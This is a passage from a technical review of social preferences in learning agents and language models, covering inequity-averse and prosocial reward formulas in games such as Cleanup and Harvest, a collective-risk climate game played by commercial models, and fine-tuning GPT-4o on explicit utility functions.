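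2p − 0.5(1 − p) > −0.5p + (1 − p)

which means p above 37.5 percent. With these payoffs, the threshold is always 75 percent times 1 − w.

A lower threshold can also raise the agent's own payoff in the long run. Two selfish players who each start out 65 percent confident that the other will hunt will both forage. Each sees the other foraging, so they keep doing it and get 1 each per round. If one of them instead has a w of 0.5, it hunts and at first loses 2 each round, but its partner sees it hunting and grows more confident. The partner needs to gain only 10 percentage points of confidence to start hunting, while the prosocial player can lose 27.5 before it stops. If their confidence changes at the same rate, they end up hunting together and get 2 each. A designer who cares only about this agent's payoff may therefore want it to care about its partner's payoff too.

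In Peysakhovich and Lerer's simulations of the two-player game, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. Coordination was harder to improve in larger groups. When four of five agents played only with the fifth, making that central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted. When all five played with one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a game where the least effort anyone made determined everyone's benefit, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

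The method also needs a partner that learns. If the partner always forages, being prosocial only hurts the agent, and in a true social dilemma the partner may exploit it. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly keep w at or below 0.5, so that the agent accepts a loss only if its partner gains more than the agent loses.

### Orientation as an angle

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for the way a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave learning agents such an orientation in the form of an angle. At each moment, the agent's observed angle is

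θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward)

where the rewards are fading totals like those of the inequity-averse agents. If the agent has 4 and the others average 2, the angle is about 27°. If everyone has the same, it is 45°, and if only the others have anything, it is 90°. Each agent also has a target angle, and it learns from

U = own reward − k · |target angle − observed angle|

where k sets the strength of the preference. McKee and colleagues call a target of 0° individualistic, 45° prosocial and 90° altruistic.

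An angle depends only on the ratio between rewards. An agent with a target of 45° is penalized for unequal shares, and its penalty is the same whether everyone has 1 apple or 100. This makes it closer to an inequity-averse agent than to an altruist with a w of 0.5. Mohamed and colleagues use the term social value orientation for a weighted sum of rewards, in which a 45° agent is rewarded when others gain, so results for "45° agents" are not comparable across papers.

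McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest called HarvestPatch. In uniform populations, every agent had the same target. In mixed populations, targets varied around a mean, with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total return | Cleanup: equality |
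|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Uniform altruists produced a lot, but most of the agents did the work while a few specialised in eating the apples and ended up with most of them. Even when every agent wants the others to have the apples, some agent has to eat them. Mohamed and colleagues found a similar split in five-agent Cleanup when they rewarded agents for the others' average gains. The group collected 1,530 apples, more than any inequity-averse group in that study, but the two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing.

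In HarvestPatch, the median agent earned 27.8 in mixed populations against 15.8 in uniform ones, and in Cleanup it earned 14.4 against 4.2. McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, but they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed populations may have done well because of their average orientation rather than their diversity. Mixed and uniform populations share an average only at 45°, where mixing made little difference to total earnings. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets was associated with slightly higher median earnings in HarvestPatch when the average was high, but the effect in Cleanup was not statistically significant.

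The evidence that the angle changes behaviour is stronger. In one mixed population per game, agents with higher target angles were less likely to eat the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which spared the patches. In Cleanup, they removed more waste and tended to go and clean while apples were still in view.

### Altruism and fairness in one formula

The utility function of Wei and colleagues rewards an agent for its partner's gains and also for equality between them. It uses a form that economists call constant elasticity of substitution. For two agents it reads:

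U = ((1 − w) · own^ρ + w · other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As before, w is the altruistic weight (the paper uses α for 1 − w). The exponent ρ (rho), which is at most 1, determines how much inequality matters. The table shows what two outcomes are worth to an agent with a w of 0.5, one where the two agents get 9 and 1 and one where both get 5.

| ρ | 9 and 1 | 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
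| Approaching 0 | 3 | 5 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Approaching −∞ | 1 | 5 |

At ρ = 0.5, for example, the unequal outcome is worth (0.5 · 3 + 0.5 · 1)² = 4. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the agent comes to care only about whichever of the two has less.

Agents ignore inequality when ρ = 1, not when ρ = 0 as Wei and colleagues write. At 1 the exponents disappear and the formula becomes the plain weighted sum (1 − w) · own + w · other. At exactly 0 the formula is undefined, because it divides by ρ, but as ρ approaches 0 it approaches own^(1−w) · other^w, a weighted geometric mean. With any w strictly between 0 and 1, that mean falls to zero when either agent has nothing, so the agent cares a great deal about inequality. The error affects how the Cleanup results should be read, because the ρ of 0.2 that Wei and colleagues chose there gives something close to the geometric mean, not the near-indifference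 to inequality that their description implies.

The experiments combined this ρ with a w of 0.7, which is very altruistic. By my calculation, an agent with these settings assigns a value of 5.12 to having 1 while its partner has 9, slightly more than the 5 it assigns to equal shares. It assigns only 2.15 to having 9 while its partner has 1. Two such agents limit each other's generosity, but an egoist could probably leave one of them to do all the cleaning. The experiments did not test this, since both agents always had the same preference.

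The formula uses each agent's return, which is the discounted rewards it collects from the current step onwards, so an agent that is cleaning now but will eat later doesn't count as poor. Wei and colleagues describe returns as expected rewards, but their training equations appear to use the rewards the agents went on to collect in each practice episode.

In two-player Cleanup with an unreliable cleaning beam, agents with the combined preference collected 0.31 apples per step, more than twice as much as either selfish or inequity-averse agents. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse pairs. With a reliable beam, both cleaned in only six of ten. In Harvest, agents with the combined preference earned 0.72 per step, again more than selfish or inequity-averse agents, but Wei and colleagues used a single random seed there, so that result is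 much weaker evidence. The inequity-averse agents were also a weak baseline if they really lacked reward traces.

In Cleanup, raising w alone made the agents clean more, although equality collapsed when w was extremely high. Lowering ρ alone hardly changed total cleaning but led the agents to share both the cleaning and the apples more evenly.

### The trouble with a shared group reward

A seemingly simpler approach is to give every agent the group's total or average reward. In principle this removes the dilemma, because all the agents then have the same objective. If cleaning makes more apples grow, the cleaner is rewarded no matter who eats them.

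Agents that share a group's reward have trouble learning which of their own actions help. Suppose five agents each receive the group's average, and one of them stands still while the others pick ten apples between them. It receives 2 points and wrongly learns by trial and error that standing still works. If it then cleans the river while the others happen to be picking less, its reward drops and it wrongly learns that cleaning doesn't help. As a group grows, each agent has less influence on its own reward, and more of that reward is noise from the other agents' actions.

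*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls rewards that come from a teammate's unseen actions "spurious", and also describes a "lazy agent" problem. Its example is a football team of two that learns from the number of goals it scores. When the weaker player shoots, the team usually does worse than if the better player had taken the shot, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves. Unlike a free rider, the lazy player shares its teammate's goal and has only learned to stay out of the way.

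Sunehag and colleagues' remedy is a network that learns to divide the team's expected reward into a sum of parts, one for each agent. Each part depends only on what that agent sees and does. This worked better than a shared reward alone in their two-player tasks, but those tasks were fully cooperative, and the agents had to train together.

Wei and colleagues also tried a shared average reward in two-player Cleanup. In all ten runs, one agent cleaned while the other ate, and equality was only 0.06. The pair spent nearly as much time cleaning as the one with the combined preference but collected about 42 percent fewer apples.

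Agents trained this way can also do poorly with unfamiliar partners. *Melting Pot* is a suite of 21 games that tests for this. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), versions of three learning algorithms that shared rewards during training did worse overall than the selfish versions. They had practised only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. Yet in Cleanup, only the reward-sharing versions learned to do significantly better than random play. Their unfamiliar partners also earned more on average, a benefit that the agents' own scores don't measure.

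*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) used reward sharing to train agents that were not easily exploited. In each training episode, Baker randomly set how much the agents shared in each other's rewards and gave each agent only a noisy estimate of those amounts. An agent that doesn't know whether its partner shares its interests has to watch what the partner does. Baker then tested the agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma without reward sharing. They cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more against a partner that always defected. This reciprocity did not emerge when teammates shared rewards equally in training and every agent knew the teams.

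During the test, Baker's agents played only for their own payoffs. They cooperated because of habits learned under shared rewards, so their cooperation is not evidence that they still had a social preference.

### Seeing what others earn

Most of these methods require each agent to receive the other agents' rewards while learning. Peysakhovich and Lerer's agent needs its partner's reward, McKee and colleagues' agents need the average of everyone else's, and Wei and colleagues' agents need each agent's rewards up to the end of the episode. A shared group reward requires only one number, which is part of its appeal.

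Rewarding agents for other agents' gains is realistic when a single developer trains them all in a simulator. After training, the agents act on what they observe and don't need to know the others' rewards. The method is much less realistic when agents from different developers keep learning after release. Mohamed and colleagues point out that self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another. If they did report their rewards, each would have a reason to exaggerate its losses so that the others would give way.

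In Mohamed and colleagues' alternative, an agent estimates what it would have earned in another's place. This also works for agents that want others to do well. In the game Escape Room, at least three of five agents must each take a penalty of 1 to pull a lever before the others can leave through a door and earn 10. Selfish learners never pulled it. Agents that counted the others' estimated gains as reward for their own actions reached the best possible total of 17 without seeing anyone else's reward, although the same three agents took the penalty in every episode. These benevolent agents also kept up their harvest in Cleanup when each could see only the area around it, while the inequity-averse version's harvest collapsed under that restriction.

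An agent that uses its own rewards to estimate other agents' rewards can be wrong. In Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues made an apple worth 2 points to two of the five agents and 1 point to the rest. Agents that estimated rewards this way still shared the harvest more evenly than agents given the true rewards, but neither kind directed more apples to the agents that received 2 points for each.

Even with access to each other's true rewards, agents still need a way to compare them. Demir and colleagues also gave agents a social value orientation in their unequal Harvest game. The low earners appeared to aim their beams at the high earners, because removing a high earner from play narrowed the gap. In a weighted sum, doubling the scale of one agent's rewards doubles their influence on every agent whose sum includes them. In all of these methods, a reward that arrives after training ends has no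 influence on what the agents learn.

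## Language models in a game of shared disaster risk

The designers of an apple-gathering agent know which social preference they gave it, because they wrote it into the reward formula. Developers of language models instead train them, without such a formula, on a vast amount of human writing and then on people's judgements of their answers. If a language model cooperates, it may have something like a social preference, or it may only have a habit of picking whatever looks like the decent answer. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tried to distinguish between these explanations in five commercial models.

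### A pool that protects everyone's savings

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees what each player paid. Nobody gets a payment back. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, there is a probability p that all six lose their remaining savings together. A fair share is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

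If everyone pays a fair share, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, which is worth 40(1 − p) on average. Reaching the target is better for the group if

20 > 40(1 − p)

which means p > 1/2. At p = 0.1, a group that pays nothing keeps 36 per player on average. At p = 0.9 it keeps only 4.

When p is above 1/2, a player who expects the other five to pay their shares does best to pay too. Holding back would make the group miss the target and leave the player with an expected 40(1 − p) at most, which is less than the 20 kept by paying. But if the other five pay nothing, one player's 40 units cannot fill the pool, so paying is a waste. Everyone paying and nobody paying are both stable outcomes, so at high risk the game is more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. When p is below 1/2, the only stable outcome is that nobody pays, which is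 also best for the group.

### What the models paid

Huynh and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. They chose models that a company could plausibly run in large numbers. The versions of Qwen and Grok they tested answer without a separate reasoning stage.

The models played 3,950 games, ten in each condition. In every round, each player's model received the rules and the full history of payments, but not the running total. The standard prompt describes the pool as a "climate account" that the group must fill, and it mentions an equal split twice. It doesn't give the player a goal.

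In self-play, six copies of one model played at eleven risk levels from 0 to 1. The table gives the average payment per player, out of 40, at three of these levels. The last three columns give the payments under a different prompt, which instructs the player to care only about its own cash.

| Model | Standard, p = 0 | Standard, p = 0.1 | Standard, p = 0.9 | Selfish goal, p = 0 | Selfish goal, p = 0.1 | Selfish goal, p = 0.9 |
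|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| *Best for the group* | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With the standard prompt, every model except Grok paid about a fair share at every positive risk level. Each of these four models' average payments above and below p = 1/2 differed by at most 0.2 units, although the best payment for the group rises by 20 units there.

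People respond to the level of risk. Huynh and colleagues report that in the original 2008 experiment, which had the same rules, half of the human groups reached the target at p = 0.9 and none did at p = 0.1. Claude and Gemini reached it in all ten games at both risk levels, even though success at p = 0.1 left each player with about 20 units instead of an average of 36. Their higher success rate at p = 0.9 is therefore not enough to show that they cooperate better than people.

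Success rates leave out other losses too. Grok's groups always reached the target, but on average they reached it by about the seventh round, and each player then paid another 13 units into the already full pool. Across all risk levels, they lost 80 percent of the payoff they could have had, compared with 21 percent for Gemini's groups. Qwen's groups reached the target in only 2 of 110 games. Nearly every player paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. If each had repeated its ninth payment in the tenth round, all 110 groups would have succeeded.

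### Payments that help nobody

At p = 0, players keep their savings whether or not the pool fills up, so paying only reduces a player's own savings. Four of the five models paid anyway, all except GPT-5.6 Luna.

No standard social preference explains these payments at zero risk, and for an egoist paying is a dominated action. An altruist has no reason to pay because nobody gains, and neither does a universalising player, because everyone would be poorer if everyone paid. An inequity-averse player might pay to avoid finishing ahead of others who have paid, but only if its β is above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out.

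Payments at low but positive risk are harder to interpret, because a player who strongly wants to avoid ending up with nothing may prefer a certain 20 to a 90 percent chance of 40. Economists often model this risk aversion with the utility function w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where w is the player's final wealth and a higher γ (gamma) means more aversion to risk. Huynh and colleagues calculate that at p = 0.1, a player prefers the certain 20 if γ is at least 0.85. If γ is 1 or more, the player prefers it at any positive risk. Under the standard prompt, Luna paid nothing at zero risk and a fair share at every other risk level, as such a player would.

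It is also unclear whether the player is supposed to want the money. Huynh and colleagues changed the prompt to find out why the models paid. Deleting the two mentions of an equal split did not significantly lower any model's average payment, and Qwen's nearly doubled. When they replaced "climate account", "must" and "disaster" with neutral words, four models still paid at zero risk. But when they added to the neutral version that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff", Claude and Gemini paid almost nothing at zero risk and Qwen paid much less, while Grok barely changed.

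Even with this goal, most of the models did not take the size of the risk into account. Claude and Gemini still contributed a fair share at p = 0.1, and only Luna contributed little at low risk and a fair share at high risk.

Huynh and colleagues did not test a prompt that tells the player to care about the group. At zero risk, a player with that goal should also pay nothing, so the test would have shown whether selfishness matters here or whether any clear goal has the same effect. I suspect that any clear goal would have the same effect on Claude and Gemini, and that both default to an equal split when the prompt gives the player no goal.

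In another 150 games, the researchers asked one player in each group which plan brings more cash on average: paying 2 every round and reaching the target, or paying nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and Luna answered correctly 84 to 100 percent of the time. In the first half of the game at p = 0.1, they answered that paying nothing brings more 97 percent of the time. Yet the same players paid 20.1 units on average at p = 0.1 and 20.3 at p = 0.9.

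A very cautious player could give these answers and still pay, since the question is only about averages. The question also sets out the two outcomes to compare, which a request for a payment does not. Even so, someone who vetted an agent by interviewing it would wrongly expect it to respond to risk when it plays.

### Partners who follow a script

Self-play cannot show how a model treats players unlike itself, so Huynh and colleagues had one model play with five scripted players, who always paid 0, always paid 2, always paid 4, or copied the group's average. The group cannot reach the target if the others always pay 0, and reaches it without the model's help if they always pay 4. In both cases the model would earn the most by paying nothing, but no model did so in any of 500 such games.

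That alone proves little, because the models were not told that their partners followed a script, and paying for a few rounds may be a sensible way to find out whether the others will join in. Payments made after the target has become impossible to reach are a cleaner test. When the partners never pay, the pool after six rounds holds only the model's own payments, which total at most 24 units. All six players together could add at most 96 more in the remaining four rounds. Unless the model has paid the maximum every round, the target is now out of reach, and further payments are pointless whatever the model believes about its partners.

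Claude, Gemini and Luna contributed almost nothing once the outcome was settled. After that point, Qwen contributed another 12.1 units with partners who never contributed and 8.1 with partners who always contributed 4. Grok contributed another 11.1 and 16.2 units, respectively. Arithmetic errors may explain some of these extra contributions, since the models had to add up the pool themselves.

Without this test, Qwen's behaviour could be mistaken for altruism. It paid 29.9 units in total when its partners paid nothing and 18.1 when they paid their fair share, as if it were trying to make up for what the others didn't pay. But it paid about 40 percent of the 29.9 units after the group could no longer reach its target.

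The models' payments depended on their partners. For every model except Grok, partner type explained between 69 and 92 percent of the variation in payments across games with the three fixed-amount scripts. Risk explained at most 5 percent, even counting its interaction with partner type, whereas it would explain half for a player who always chose the most profitable response. Luna came closest to free-riding, paying only 4.5 units when its partners always paid 4.

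### One missing payment

Games with mixed groups showed that paying only the fair share leaves no margin if another player pays less. If five Gemini players pay 20 each and one Qwen player skips the last round, the pool ends at 118, short of the target. Groups made up entirely of Gemini players always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of five Luna players and one Qwen player reached it in 9 of 30.

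A single Qwen player never caused a group of Claude or Grok players to miss the target, because they pay a little or a lot more than necessary. Adding one Grok player to five Qwen players was enough to reach the target in 25 of 30 games. Overpaying is wasteful among copies of the same model, but it protects a mixed group when a partner stops contributing. It also encourages free-riding. Luna's payment fell to 10.5 units when it played with five Grok players.

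Huynh and colleagues then used the payoffs from these games to simulate agents that copy whoever earns more. An agent occasionally compares its earnings with another's, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to switch to the other's model. When the whole population was a single group of six, this process favoured Qwen. Players in the same group face the same pool and the same lottery, so whoever pays less comes out ahead of the others, even if skipping a payment ruins the group. At p = 0.9, the models favoured by this process reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent for a model picked at random.

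In a population of 30 whose members met in random groups of six, Gemini won at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9. Suppose that at p = 0.9 a Qwen player in a group of Gemini players misses a payment, and the group fails as a result. The Gemini players expect a tenth of the 20 units they have left, or 2, and the Qwen player expects a tenth of 22, or 2.2. Qwen is ahead within that group, but Gemini players in groups without Qwen keep the full 20. Once agents also compare themselves with members of other groups, making their own group fail no longer gives them an advantage. The switch happened with as few as seven or eight agents. However, the winner changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the models.

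### Do reasoning models free-ride?

Reasoning models write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In 2025, two teams found that these models often cooperated less than models without reasoning. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared the two kinds in six one-shot games. In their public goods game, four players could each contribute to a project that doubled the money and shared it equally. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials.

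| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 |

The paired models differ in more than reasoning. For example, o1 is not simply GPT-4o with reasoning switched on. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o break the decision into steps, and with 15 steps its cooperation fell from 96 to 33 percent. GPT-4o wrote these steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The procedure may therefore have introduced a selfish goal as well as more reasoning. In the disaster game, an explicit selfish goal also eliminated most of the payments made at zero risk.

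These results have two possible explanations. Reasoning may weaken the models' concern for others, or the models may never have had much concern and cooperated out of a habit that calculation interrupts. The public goods game cannot distinguish between these explanations because every contribution helps somebody. For each unit contributed, the contributor loses a net half unit and the other three players gain 1.5 units between them.

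In Li and Shirado's experiment, groups of four GPT-4o copies earned 3,932 points on average over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 copies earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer public goods game. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens and chose to join either a group without sanctions or one whose members could reward or punish one another at their own expense. Copies of Llama-3.3-70B, which does not reason before answering, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in the experiment the game was based on. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and gave at most a quarter of its tokens 69 percent of the time.

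With OpenAI's o3-mini, though, average contributions rose with the reasoning setting, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The figure for the high setting comes from a single run, and free-riding was also most common at that setting, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that reasoning makes models steadily more selfish.

Every model tested, even the cooperative ones, gave more rewards than punishments to enforce cooperation, whereas the human participants did the opposite.

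All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models vary widely in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37 percent for people in comparable one-shot games. Anthropic's four frontier models all cooperated between 69 and 71.5 percent of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models did so 6.3 percent of the time or less. This gap suggests that a developer's training choices strongly affect cooperation, although model size may also contribute, since the comparison is between large and small models.

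Some current reasoning models clearly respond to their partners. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Taken together, these models cooperated about five times as much with generous partners as with extortionate ones, so the free-riding seen in 2025 does not generalize to all reasoning models. But a selfish player may also reciprocate in a repeated game, so this result is not evidence of a social preference. The study also did not repeat the zero-risk and settled-outcome tests, which Huynh and colleagues ran on only five models, in English and in a single game.

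### Estimating a model's preferences from its choices

Economists at the Federal Reserve and Stanford have tried to measure models' preferences directly. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave mostly small, freely downloadable models a version of the dictator game. If the recipient rejected the offer, the dictator kept everything. Most models offered about half, but Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing.

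Cook and colleagues fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the offers. In that formula, α is the weight on being behind and β is the weight on being ahead, though their paper swaps the two symbols. A dictator that gives away one more unit loses that unit and narrows its lead by two, so an even split is best once β exceeds 1/2. The estimates, which the paper reports as logarithms, correspond to a β of about 1.5 for Microsoft's Phi 4 and 3.7 for OLMo 2, compared with a human average of about 0.3. Of the models with estimates, only Llama 4 Maverick was below 1/2.

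A preference for even splits implies a β above 1/2, but the offers don't determine how far above. The fitted model includes a noise term for randomness in the choices, and its predicted offers depend only on how steeply utility rises up to the even split and falls beyond it, relative to that noise. These two relative slopes are not enough to identify α, β and the noise separately. For Mistral Small 3.1, the published estimates are a β of 1.53, an α of 2.09 and noise of 0.29, but a β of 0.85, an α of 0.38 and noise of 0.10 predict the same pattern of offers. The conclusion that most of these models dislike being ahead more than the average person does may well be right, but these data are not enough to estimate how much more.

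Some of the generosity may also come from a misunderstanding. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 percent by saying that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That is good advice in the ultimatum game, where a rejected proposer gets nothing. Here the dictator loses nothing if the offer is rejected, so the offer may reflect needless caution about rejection. A formula that infers a dislike of inequality from every offer cannot account for such caution.

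*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more careful method, which estimates a model's altruism and aversion to inequality together with how precisely the model chooses and how often it lapses. The method pools choices from several kinds of test, including allocations that give the model more than the other party and allocations that give it less.

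The wording of the game also mattered. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving about 1 percent when asked to advise the dictator, but when asked to be the dictator it gave about 16 percent in one wording and 44 percent in another. When Cook and colleagues disguised the game as a currency trade, in which the "gift" became a discount to an institutional buyer, offers generally moved towards zero. They take this as a sign that the models' fairness is fragile. I'm less sure, because many fair-minded people would also see no reason to give such a buyer a discount.

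Cook and colleagues also estimated patience. Each model played an unemployed worker who received a daily benefit and a new job offer each day, and who would keep the first job they accepted for life. The researchers calculated each model's discount factor from the lowest wage it accepted. The averages mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.8 per day. Even at 0.8, a payoff a month away is worth about a thousandth of the same payoff today, so a model this impatient would be a poor starting point for an agent meant to protect later generations.

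These figures are not good evidence of a stable trait, though. For the same model and prompt, the estimates typically varied by 0.2 to 0.3 around their average, and describing the job search as the sale of an asset changed several models' estimates by more than that. The job-search prompt also told the models to maximise their lifetime income, so a low discount factor may reflect poor calculation rather than impatience. Each prompt gave a daily chance of dying, which should reduce the lowest wage a worker will accept. It had no significant effect on that wage for seven of the eight models, and raised it for the eighth.

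## Fine-tuning language models on an explicit utility function

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples or rewards, is one way to give a language model a social preference. Lu and colleagues used the combined formula they had fitted to GPT-4o's choices, which has weights for envy (α), guilt (β) and universalising (κ). This time they chose the weights themselves, worked out what a player with those weights would do, and trained GPT-4o on the answers. Because they knew the target preference, they could check how much of it the model had learned.

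### GPT-4o before fine-tuning

In 50 separate sessions, GPT-4o played the 18 games that van Leeuwen and Alger had given people. Six were sequential prisoner's dilemmas, in which the second player sees the first player's move. Six were trust games, in which the first player can invest money that then grows, and the second player either returns a share or keeps everything. The other six were ultimatum games in which the first player can offer only an equal split of 100 points or a fixed unequal split. If the second player rejects the unequal split, both players get 10 points.

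GPT-4o cooperated far more than people had. It opened the prisoner's dilemma with cooperation 97 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for people. The payoffs also had little effect on its choices. When the other player had cooperated, and cooperating in return earned 45 points while defecting earned 90, GPT-4o cooperated 90 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for people. When the payoffs were 75 and 80, GPT-4o cooperated 98 percent of the time and people about half the time. GPT-4o predicted that only 53 percent of others would open with cooperation, far below its own rate, while people's guesses were close to their own behaviour.

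These results depend on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o cooperated after a defection 95 percent of the time when given the human subjects' instructions, and 2 percent of the time when given the researchers' adapted prompt. Lu and colleagues describe the two patterns as qualitatively similar, but a player who cooperates with defectors has quite different preferences from one who punishes them.

Describing a preference in the prompt did not reliably make the model act on it. GPT-4o was told to act as a purely self-interested participant, but it still cooperated every time the other player had cooperated, although defecting would always have earned it more points. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports the opposite failure, in which models given an explicit moral context often ignore it when acting morally would lower their payoff.

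### From a formula to 400 examples

Lu and colleagues wrote 400 training examples for each of two agents, all using the sequential prisoner's dilemma and each with different payoffs between 0 and 100. The self-interested agent has all three weights set to zero. The universalising agent has a κ of 0.5 and zero weight on envy and guilt. Both agents assume that other players behave like the people in the experiment, of whom 33 percent cooperate when moving first, 28 percent cooperate in response to cooperation, and 11 percent cooperate in response to defection.

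In one published example, two cooperators get 81 each and two defectors get 38 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator 34. The self-interested agent first considers what to do as second mover. After cooperation, defecting brings 90 instead of 81, and after defection it brings 38 instead of 34, so the agent defects either way. As first mover, it compares two expected payoffs:

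cooperating: 0.28 · 81 + 0.72 · 34 = 47.16

defecting: 0.11 · 90 + 0.89 · 38 = 43.72

It cooperates because enough people reciprocate to make cooperation worthwhile. The example sets out these steps and ends with the answer "1|0|0", where 1 stands for cooperating.

The universalising agent's utility also depends on what it would get if the other player used the same strategy. The table applies both formulas to these payoffs, with each agent equally likely to move first or second. A strategy consists of an agent's move when it goes first, its response to cooperation and its response to defection.

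| Strategy | Expected payoff against people | Payoff if both players use it | Average of the two (κ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, defect, defect | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |
| Cooperate, cooperate, defect | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |
| Cooperate, cooperate, cooperate | 48.3 | 81 | 64.7 |
| Defect, defect, defect | 49.4 | 38 | 43.7 |

The self-interested agent picks the strategy with the highest figure in the first column, and the universalising agent picks the one with the highest figure in the last column. Both start by cooperating, but only the universalising agent rewards a partner who has cooperated.

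To keep the model from learning a similar preference instead, the researchers selected 320 of the 400 examples so that the right answer differed from what altruistic or inequity-averse players would do.

The printed template for the universalising agent's reasoning contains a slip. When the agent decides how to answer a defection, the template counts the universalising term only if the agent itself would open by cooperating, when it should count the term only if the agent would open by defecting. Following the template literally would mean cooperating with a defector in the example above. The trained agent mostly didn't do that, so its final answers were probably right even if some of its reasoning was wrong.

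### What the model learned

The next table shows the percentage of the time each player chose each action, averaged over the six sets of payoffs. The last column shows results for o3-mini, a reasoning model with no fine-tuning on these games.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Universalising agent | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: opens with cooperation | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 | 1 |
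| Answers cooperation with cooperation | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 | 1 |
| Answers defection with cooperation | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Trust game: invests | 44 | 97 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Returns a share | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 | 0 |
| Ultimatum game: offers an equal split | 51 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91 | 92 | 56 | 49 | 100 |

Lu and colleagues then estimated the agents' weights from these choices.

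| | α (envy) | β (guilt) | κ (universalising) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Self-interested agent, intended | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested agent, measured | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Universalising agent, intended | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Universalising agent, measured | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The universalising agent's κ came close to its target, but the agent kept most of GPT-4o's original guilt. The self-interested agent lost much of its guilt, but its κ moved in the wrong direction. By these estimates, this agent dislikes being ahead about as much as the average person and universalises more. The researchers suggest that κ is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to behave as it does, or that the training set was too small.

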